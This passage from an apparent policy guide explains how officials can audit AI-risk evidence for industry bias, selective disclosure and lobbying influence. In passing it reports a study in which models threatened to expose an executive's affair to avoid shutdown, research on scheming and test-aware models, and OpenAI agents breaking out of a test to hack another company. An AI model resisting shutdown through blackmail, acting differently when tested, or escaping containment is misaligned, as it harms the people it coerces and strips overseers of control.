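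These ties can be hard to see. According to Bosten and Kleinberg, the main language-processing conferences don't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although academic journals do. An official may need to look up an influential paper's authors one by one. The most cited papers are a good place to start, because Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers that acknowledged no funding.

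The number of models companies build may matter more than any count of authors. A professor who wants to study a frontier model has to study one that a company built, and in 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. In an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that academics' reliance on corporate partners for computing power shapes the questions they ask. She gives no example of a question that someone dropped, but a researcher who will need a company's computers in the future has an obvious reason not to annoy it.

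Strauss and colleagues provide the best evidence on which topics get studied. Company safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. Research on bias is now left to universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medical and financial use, persuasion, misinformation or copyright.

The figure for universities was only 6%, however. Academics should have done far more if commercial interest were the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that nobody outside the companies has records of how people use deployed models, so more academic funding alone wouldn't close the gap. Small differences in this study deserve little weight, because the researchers found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

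### Gaps that nobody planned

Researchers tend to study what they can measure. A developer can run a maths benchmark overnight, but a researcher studying whether chatbots weaken children's writing has to follow the children for years, and the chatbots change in the meantime. Casper and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks are popular because they are simple and portable, but that these same qualities make them poor guides to effects on society. Unprecedented accidents are even harder to study because there are no past cases to count.

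Researchers also tend to study people like themselves. Western research on AI fairness focuses on race and gender. Casper and colleagues contrast this with India, which has 22 official languages, more religious conflict and the legacy of caste. A model could pass American tests for bias and still treat people of different castes unequally.

Some users are missing from the data because of how companies collect it. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for analysing conversations, covers people who use Anthropic's own app but leaves out the businesses that build products on its models. Those businesses have to add many of their own safeguards, and there is little or no published research on how well they do it.

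A grid can show these gaps. An official lists the groups that use or are affected by a system down the side and the possible harms along the top, then writes in each box any existing studies and how long they lasted. For chatbots in schools, the grid might show a dozen short studies of cheating by American undergraduates and none of children under 12. An empty box doesn't show that the harm is absent, or that a company hid it. A ministry can commission the missing research if the obstacle is money, but it will have to obtain any data that only the developer has.

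### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Critics of AI companies often compare them with tobacco companies, which deliberately did much of what the previous examples describe. Abdalla and Abdalla recount how a 1952 article in *Reader's Digest* told the American public about the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1954 the tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers.

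Most of the tobacco companies' research money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They also looked for other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The companies then cited their research funding in court as proof of social responsibility. Litigation did not expose their motives until 1998.

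Fossil-fuel companies have also paid universities. CAAD's *A Billion Little Lies* (2026), a campaign coalition's summary of an academic study, puts the total at over $1 billion since 2010. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* reports that MIT's Energy Initiative has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45% of it from oil and gas companies. Although these sums show that universities depend on the industry, they don't show that the money changed any results, and the MIT centre works on low-carbon energy.

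Some of this history applies to AI. Technology companies increased their spending on AI ethics as public opinion turned against them, and Google has advertised how many papers on responsible AI it has published. Companies can choose which questions get money, and well-meaning researchers can adapt to what funders like. Peer review didn't protect research on smoking from these pressures, so there is little reason to expect it to protect research on AI.

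Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to tobacco companies, but they say they can't prove that technology companies also mean to distort research, because no lawsuit has produced the necessary documents. They concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes. A regulator could reasonably want people to smoke less, but it has no similar reason to want people to use less AI in general.

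AI is also harder than tobacco to study without the industry's cooperation. A scientist could buy cigarettes in a shop and follow smokers for decades without asking a tobacco company, but studying how people use a chatbot requires records that only the developer has. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore accept that critics of AI may have to take on conflicts of interest to do their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also oppose a complete separation of companies and universities, because it would cut academics off from data they can't get elsewhere.

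### Slant towards danger

Unlike tobacco companies, which denied that their products were dangerous, AI developers quite often announce that theirs are. Strauss and colleagues are critical of company research, but they note that Anthropic documented people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts, which only the developer was well placed to discover. They also found that safety and reliability research makes up about 15% of the companies' papers, compared with about 12% of the universities', though some of that work simply improves the product.

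Company researchers vary in how freely they can choose what to publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics, after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said she had resigned.

Safety researchers outside the companies also have interests. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the largest funders of their work, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gets early access from OpenAI and Anthropic and free computing credits from the laboratories it works with, according to Hatheway. Critics of industry research have interests too. Strauss and colleagues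 belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure, with money from three foundations. One member of the team, Tim O'Reilly, is also affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media, and copyright is among the neglected topics they identify. None of this makes the team's counts wrong, but an official should treat such ties in the same way as a company grant.

The way a study is designed can also exaggerate a danger. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Many of the models, including Anthropic's own, threatened to expose an executive's affair when he planned to shut them down. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use. The experiment shows that models can do this, but not how often they would. In *Lessons from a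 Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects. Researchers have a reason to look for dramatic transcripts, because one gets far more attention than a thousand uneventful tests.

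Some sceptics accuse developers of frightening governments for profit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Casper and colleagues quote a milder objection from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who says that talk of AI's added risks still rests largely on hypotheticals. Both men have a background in technology investment, and investors may lose money if governments regulate AI heavily. But neither their interests nor Anthropic's show who is right. Neither man's remark compares a developer's warnings with independent tests or later events, which would be needed to show that the developer exaggerates.

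A company's warning is more likely to be sincere if acting on it costs the company money. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity risks. That decision meant giving up sales, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity than a warning in a launch announcement, although it also brought the company publicity. Sincere people can still be wrong about the size of a risk. Whether a finding is alarming or reassuring, officials can ask how many set-ups the researchers tried before the one they reported, how often the behaviour occurred, what happened in a comparable harmless scenario, and whether anyone without a stake in the answer has repeated the test.

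## Tracing whose evidence lawmakers and agencies hear

Even when the research on a risk is balanced, an official may see a lopsided selection of it, because much of it arrives through people who want a particular decision. The official can check for this by reviewing the submissions, briefings, testimony and meeting notes behind the decision.

### Auditing the file

A spreadsheet is enough to track the evidence an office receives, with a row for each piece and columns for who submitted it, who produced it, who paid for it and whether the office asked for it.

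Finding out who produced the evidence takes the most work, because the official has to follow citations back to whoever measured or saw something. Suppose a trade association's letter cites a news story, which cites a think tank's report, which takes its figure from a developer's blog post. All four documents agree, but they rely on the same measurement. The figure may still be right, and the developer may be the only one with the data, but the official should count it once and note that the developer has a stake in the issue.

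Officials can more easily see whose evidence is missing if they list the people a decision would affect before they read the file. For a rule on AI in hiring, the list might include job applicants, small employers, makers of recruitment software and lawyers who take discrimination cases. If applicants appear only in a survey run by an employers' group, officials know to contact applicants directly.

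An official also needs some idea of what is normal, such as how often companies cite themselves. Tran and colleagues' study of public comments is the best guide for US agencies.

### What public comments cite

The team searched the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, for notices about AI. They kept 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. The dockets came from ten agencies and drew 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and also removed supplementary attachments and copies from mass campaigns. That left 2,664 comments. The paper lists only 26 dockets for one of its statistical models and doesn't explain the difference.

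Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the citations. To check it, the team marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of these, depending on the type of citation, and at least 80% of what it returned was correct. The team sorted 26,540 citations into four types, mostly by matching web addresses and legal formats. Claude Opus 5 looked up many of the rest, and a hand check of 623 of its answers found three mistakes. The sorting of commenters was less reliable. The AI tool used for it got 84 of 100 test cases right, though the team kept only its higher-confidence answers.

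The table compares each group with businesses, for comments of the same length. A figure of 2 means twice as many citations.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | About 8 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | No clear difference |
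| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | No clear difference | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The paper gives the universities' figure for research articles as 7.84 in its text and 8.16 in a chart. The margin of error for the 8.16 figure runs from 4.56 to 14.60, so the number can't be stated more exactly than "about eight".

Businesses mostly cited websites, which can be anything from a technical report to a company blog. Trade associations cited much more law and government material than the businesses they often represent. Tran and colleagues suggest this reflects a division of labour, in which businesses argue from experience and their associations make the legal case. An official who reads only the businesses' letters will therefore underestimate how well documented the industry's position is.

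Of the citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. There was no reliable difference between groups in how much they relied on preprints. By the time of the study, 401 of the 921 different preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. AI researchers routinely publish this way, so a preprint isn't a warning sign, but the official may want to ask an outside expert to read any that a decision depends on.

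Self-citation was also common across all types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses were not reliably more likely to do so than others. But 38 commenters made 54.8% of all the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so officials need to check for self-citation organisation by organisation.

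In Tran and colleagues' data, about 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts their statement at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and the team suggests studying it further.

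### What this means for information capture

Companies' public comments contain fewer citations than almost anyone else's. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies would use comments to bury agencies in technical material, which should mean many citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory, and add that companies' thin citations are hard to reconcile with their calls for evidence-based policy.

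However, the study is a weaker test of flooding than it appears. The main comparison holds length constant, so a company that sent 60 pages where others sent ten would not stand out. Businesses also filed more comments than any other group (709 of 2,664). And when a company describes its own unpublished tests, it has nobody to cite, so its claim isn't counted, even though the agency may have no other source for it and no way to check it.

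Tracing citations also misses first-hand experience. One of the campaign letters the team removed came from an artist in the animation industry, who said that AI systems trained on work like theirs were taking away their living. The letter cites no sources, but an agency studying AI and jobs would want to know how many artists have had the same experience.

The study also doesn't show whose evidence changed anything, since many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, perhaps to have a record they can defend in court. But Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, do have more influence on final rules. Comparing the draft and final rules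 for changes each group requested is a better check than counting mentions, although an agency may have made a change for its own reasons.

Because civil society groups cite every type of source, Tran and colleagues also describe them as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options a regulator considers. This is generous, since a campaigner can cite a statute, a study and a news story that all favour the same policy, and Tran and colleagues didn't record which policies the comments supported.

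### Hearings and private meetings

Hearing transcripts show what legislators heard and from whom. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She writes that ten of the 16 participants were industry representatives, but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses, so industry's share was either 63% or 48%. Neither figure quite fits her claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry.

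Leach's examples of how claims spread are more useful than the count. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that the company hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but said its current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat. Academics could be just as careless with their claims. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had signed a call to pause AI development, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more without telling the senators how he got that figure. Because Leach chose these examples, they don't show how often people drop caveats, but staff can easily check a briefing against the transcript.

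Who invited a witness may reveal more than who employs them. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) describes a House hearing on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Republicans' three witnesses came from two think tanks and a university, and all three argued for overriding state laws. Counting only industry witnesses would have missed them. Committees and think tanks aligned with different parties also cite largely different research, so it helps to ask the other party's staff what they are reading.

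Private meetings leave much less of a record. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) identified 3,570 people in federal lobbying disclosures who lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' income from AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million.

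These figures are imprecise because they give full weight to a lobbyist who mentioned AI once among a dozen other issues and omit one who wrote "energy infrastructure" but meant data centres. Tanglis and O'Grady also say that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that.

Lobbying spending kept rising in 2026. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae's headline gives a total of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026)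 puts Meta's third-quarter spending at $5.9 million. Small differences between companies mean little because each can choose between accounting methods.

These disclosures give subjects and sums but leave out what the lobbyist claimed, which is their main weakness for someone auditing a file. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Only the people in those meetings know what evidence came up. An official can fix this for their own office by asking visitors for their factual claims in writing and adding them to the file.

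### When a developer drafts the law

Companies sometimes supply the legal text as well as the evidence. In October 2026, news emerged that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft federal bill on the safety of the most powerful models. It would require large developers to test their models, publish the findings, protect whistleblowers and allow regular reviews by outside evaluators. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, adds that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

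Lawmakers have good reasons to read a bill drafted by an AI company. Legislative staff rarely know which tests a developer can run or how long they take, and a company that knows can turn a vague aim into a workable requirement. Anthropic would also have to obey the bill it proposed. Its spokesperson told The Business Times (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that the text follows a framework the company had promoted since June, so its position was already public.

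Whoever writes the first draft of a bill chooses the definitions that everyone else then debates. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The government could not use this power against a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, however strong the evidence. Congress may want that limit, but it should recognize that a developer proposed it.

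Critics suspect that Anthropic has a commercial motive for supporting AI regulation. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the company gave $40 million to a political group that has backed candidates who favour AI oversight. It quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, as saying that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt most start-ups, so the criticism is more plausible if the competitors are other large developers that test their models less than Anthropic does.

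A company's advice to lawmakers can change quickly, as OpenAI's did. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, its law on frontier developers' safety reporting, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to Europe's code of practice or to an agreement with a federal agency. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a further California law on independent auditors. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that he said this around the time the governor's office announced Newsom had signed the auditor law, which was too late to help it pass.

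OpenAI may well have changed its mind after its agents broke out of a test in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. But both positions are also consistent with preferring one national standard to separate state rules, and a national law could weaken California's existing rules. Officials should treat both positions as statements of what OpenAI wanted at the time, and look elsewhere for evidence of how large the risk is.

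Legislative staff can treat a developer's draft bill as one more submission. They can ask which of its duties the company already performs, since those add little burden, and compare each clause with rival proposals, such as the one six House members made in July 2026 for security audits by government-accredited auditors. A limit that appears only in the developer's draft needs a justification from someone other than the developer. Legislators should also disclose who supplied the text, particularly as Anthropic declined to say how widely it had pitched its bill.

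### Asking a standing panel instead

Few offices have time to trace every source, so governments have also set up expert panels to assess the evidence for everyone. The two main ones are a group chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and a newer United Nations panel.

Governments and international bodies nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and a separate group of researchers writes the text. The 2025 edition had a secretariat from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Companies comment on drafts. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name 30 reviewers from civil society and 18 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

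These lists can be audited the same way. NASSCOM appears under civil society, although it is the trade association of India's technology companies. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reviewed the 2025 edition, is missing from the 2026 list. Neither list shows what a reviewer asked for or whether the writers agreed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its reviewers' comments with the writers' replies. Doing the same for these reviews would let readers see whether a developer had softened a passage about its own products.

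The report's 2025 edition describes disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. Describing this disagreement is more honest than forcing a consensus, but the report would be more useful if it also gave a rough count of how many experts hold each view and where they work.

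The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This stops any one company from dominating the panel, but it doesn't limit how many members have industry ties, and disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without recommending any, so governments still have to decide questions on which experts disagree.

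Panels like these are most useful for showing what researchers broadly agree on and who disagrees. They work more slowly than the companies they study, and they rely mainly on published work. If a developer has not published its worst results, even a panel with no conflicts of interest will probably underestimate the risk.

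## Correcting a judgement for results that were withheld

An official who suspects that a developer has withheld its bad results can still learn something from the good ones it published. To judge how much, the official can compare how likely the developer would be to publish those results if its system were dangerous with how likely it would be if the system were safe. The bigger the difference, the more the official can learn from them.

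Passers-by learn very little from one glowing review taped to a restaurant's door, because almost any restaurant can find one. They learn more from a hygiene grade if every restaurant has to display its grade, good or bad. Most evidence from developers falls between the two, and simple arithmetic helps to show where.

### One clean result, or one of five

All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are dangerous. An official who knows nothing else about a system would put the chance that it is dangerous at 20%. A safety test flags 60% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, so 80 dangerous systems and 720 safe ones get a clean result. If a developer publishes a clean result and the official takes it at face value, the official would put the chance that the system is dangerous at 80 in 800, or 10%.

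Now suppose that each developer ran five such tests and would publish a clean result whenever it had one. The tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a system is dangerous, we learn nothing about one test's result from the others. The developer of a dangerous system publishes nothing only if all five tests raise flags. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.078, so it happens for about 16 of the 200 dangerous systems. The other 184 have at least one clean result, and so do practically all of the 800 safe systems. The chance that a system with a published clean result is dangerous is therefore 184 in 984, or about 18.7%.

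The official has read the same document in both cases, but in the second it provides almost no evidence. Even one hidden test makes a difference. If the developer ran two tests and published only a clean one, the chance would be about 14%.

The five tests are very informative if the developer publishes all of them:

| What the official learns | Dangerous systems that fit | Safe systems that fit | Chance of danger |
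|---|---|---|---|
| One test, clean | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| One clean result, chosen from five tests | 184 | 800 | 18.7% |
| Five tests, all clean | 2 | 472 | 0.4% |
| Five tests, two flags | 46 | 58 | 44% |
| Five tests, four flags | 52 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

Odds give a quicker way to calculate the last three rows. The official starts with odds of danger of 200 to 800, or 0.25. Each flag multiplies the odds by 6, because a flag is six times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one (0.6 ÷ 0.1). Each clean result multiplies them by 0.444 (0.4 ÷ 0.9). Two flags and three clean results give 0.25 × 6 × 6 × 0.444 × 0.444 × 0.444, or about 0.79. The chance of danger is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so here it is 0.79 ÷ 1.79, or 44%. Five clean results give odds of 0.0043, and four flags with one clean result give odds of 144.

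An official can get much of this benefit just by learning how many tests the developer ran, and developers may be more willing to share that number than the results. Suppose a developer ran five tests and published three clean results. If it publishes every clean result, the other two tests must have raised flags, and the chance of danger is 44%. If the official doesn't know the number but thinks one test and five are equally likely, a single clean result lowers the chance to about 15%.

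The face-value figure of 10% is right if the developer named the test in advance and promised to publish the result whatever it was. Clinical trial registries are based on the same idea.

### An empty incident file

Developers and agencies often say that they know of no serious incidents. Surgeons used to make similar claims about keyhole operations. In response, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than about 30, we can be 95% confident that its true chance is at most 3/n. The rule works because an event with a chance of 3/n would fail to appear in n cases only about 5% of the time.

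If a chatbot has had 10,000 uses and no reported incidents, the upper bound on its incident rate is 3 in 10,000. But this assumes that people report every incident. If they report only one in ten, the upper bound is ten times higher, at 3 in 1,000. Even if there had been 30 incidents in those 10,000 uses, there would still be about a 4% chance that nobody reported any of them.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the chance of a problem stays the same, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, points out. Neither assumption is quite true of a chatbot, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other and the developer keeps updating the model. If the 10,000 uses came from 50 people, and each person would meet the problem either every time or never, the file contains only 50 independent cases. The upper bound is then 6%, before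 any allowance for unreported incidents.

Treating an upper bound as a best guess can mislead an official who is comparing or combining risks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism builds up. For example, if none of ten kinds of incident occurred in 10,000 uses, the upper bound for each kind is 3 in 10,000. Adding the ten bounds gives 30 in 10,000, but the bound for any of the ten occurring is still 3 in 10,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of "conservative", by starting with what people already know about the risk, such as the record of similar products, and reporting the whole range of plausible values.

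### What silence means

Sometimes a developer publishes nothing about a risk. A well-known argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981, is that the audience should then assume the worst.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it, but can't fake a different one. If they all stay silent, an official can only assume that each has the average score of 60. The developers with 80 and 100 publish, because they score above that. The official now assumes that a silent developer has a score of 40, the average of those left. The developer with 60 therefore publishes too. The last two average 30, so the one with 40 also publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and everyone can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, governments would hardly need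 to make disclosure compulsory.

Correcting for withheld results often fails because the audience can't tell whether the other side has any evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) used this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which they could release without harming the firm's earnings. Shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

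The invented safety test shows how much this matters. If officials know that a developer ran the test once and would have published a clean result, its silence means that the test raised a flag. The test flags 120 dangerous systems and 80 safe ones, so the chance of danger is 60%. Now suppose that half of all developers never run the test. The silent group then includes 100 dangerous and 400 safe systems that are untested, plus 60 dangerous and 40 safe ones that were flagged. The chance of danger is 160 in 600, or 27%. A developer with a bad result therefore gains a lot by leaving it unclear whether it ever ran the test.

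Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, proved that this kind of doubt always rules out full disclosure in their model. They begin with Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, who said 64 times in a four-hour Senate hearing in 2007 that he could not recall the answer. Senators from his own party were perplexed because he was known for his superb memory. Officials can sometimes use similar background knowledge. For example, a developer that sells a biology assistant to laboratories has probably checked the assistant's answers about viruses.

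The same paper shows that a sender who wants a moderate reaction may disclose middling results and withhold both extremes, not just the bad one. A developer might do this if it wanted its model to seem powerful enough to impress investors but not so powerful that a government restricts it. In that case, silence could mean very good or very bad news, and a published warning would not prove that the developer had released its worst results.

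Silence also reveals nothing to someone who doesn't know what is missing. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a seller has a quality rating that the buyer has never heard of. The buyer doesn't notice that the rating is missing, so a seller with a below-average rating can safely leave it out. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper likewise found in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* that unravelling works when the audience knows all the possibilities but can fail when it doesn't. An official who has never heard that models can behave differently when they recognise a test will not wonder why a system card leaves the subject out. A list of what a developer must know helps because it makes the official think of the question first.

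Another difficulty arises when the audience has only a few choices, as policymakers often do. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies this case. Suppose an agency can only approve a model or delay it, and approves any model whose chance of being dangerous seems below 15%. A developer whose true figure is 5% gains nothing by proving it if a vague but true statement that the risk is "under 25%" also gets approval. A developer at 20% can then make the same statement. If enough of the developers who make it are low-risk, the agency may be right to approve them as a group, but it won't find out which ones are above 15%.

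People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which a sender held information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and hid bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they were told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. The senders who hid information also guessed fairly accurately how receivers would react. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. Policymakers may need the same help, because an official who reads a few system cards a year seldom finds out what was missing from them.

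### Misleading people with real studies

The evidence so far has come from one developer, but an interested party can also choose from a whole field's published research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this selection, based on the tobacco industry.

In the model, scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that the old treatment works 50% of the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than the old one. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it and share their results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs with the same kind of arithmetic as in the five-test example. Policymakers run no tests. They start out doubting the new treatment and hear from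 some of the scientists, and also from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

The propagandist invents nothing and every study is honest, yet in many versions of the model the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. A treatment that works 55% of the time will, by chance, help fewer than half the patients in about a quarter of ten-patient studies, so a field that runs many small studies keeps producing real results that point the wrong way.

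The propagandist did less well when each policymaker listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, or when the studies were large. If each study had 1,000 patients, fewer than one study in 1,000 would make the old treatment look better. Increasing the total number of scientists did not generally help. If each policymaker still heard from the same number, the extra scientists mostly gave the propagandist more results to choose from.

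In another version, the propagandist ran its own studies and published only the favourable ones. Its best tactic was to split its budget into the smallest studies possible. With 1,000 one-patient studies, it could publish the 450 or so failures and make the treatment look useless, but one study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly have shown that it worked. A developer could do something similar by dividing a large safety test into many small ones, so officials should prefer the pooled result. Running its own studies also cost the propagandist money, and Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's research is often more effective and harder to detect.

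A third version replaced the propagandist with a journalist who gave policymakers one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly, and the journalist never made their beliefs more accurate. A legislative committee that invites one witness from each side may have the same effect if most of the evidence points one way.

These simulations can show that selective sharing could mislead policymakers, but not how often it does. Their main limit is that the simulated policymakers take every result at face value. They don't allow for the fact that this source sends only bad news about the treatment, and they may count a study twice if it reaches them by two routes. The propagandist had less influence when the team removed the double counting. A policymaker who allowed for the selection would presumably do even better, but the team left that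 for future work.

### Shifting a field with money

Correcting for withheld results doesn't help when research is biased but nothing was withheld. Drug companies tilted research on irregular heartbeat just by choosing whom to fund. *Experimentation by industrial selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses that case and a computer model to show that funding choices can bias research without anyone changing their mind or hiding a study.

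Bernard Lown at Harvard suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent sudden death, but he warned that the drugs could also make the problem worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Other researchers measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. The drug companies funded the researchers who used this faster measure. When one of those researchers, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial in 1989 showed that the drugs increased deaths, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

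In the computer model, 20 scientists compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each scientist's methods make the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. From time to time a scientist leaves, and a newcomer adopts the methods of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many experiments. A company then pays for extra experiments by scientists whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a few percentage points.

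Even modest funding made the scientists less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced their chances further. The funded scientists produced more results and trained more newcomers. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same methods, because the company had nobody to favour.

Holman and Bruner also added a public funder to their model. When the funder backed the most productive scientists, it made the bias worse, because some of them were productive thanks to the company's money. It helped when it ignored company-funded experiments in choosing whom to support. A government that wants to balance industry's influence on AI research could therefore increase that influence by giving grants to the researchers who have published most.

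The model probably exaggerates how long such a bias lasts. The scientists in the model never discover that their methods are misleading, whereas real cardiologists eventually ran a trial that measured deaths, and some of the trial's leaders had taken industry money. The model also assumes that the company can tell which methods will make its product look good. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that the company may only need to convince regulators that scientists still disagree. An official who suspects this kind of bias should look at what each study counted as success. For example, a chatbot may look much safer in a study that counts how often it refuses a single harmful request than in one that follows long conversations.

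### When the correction goes wrong

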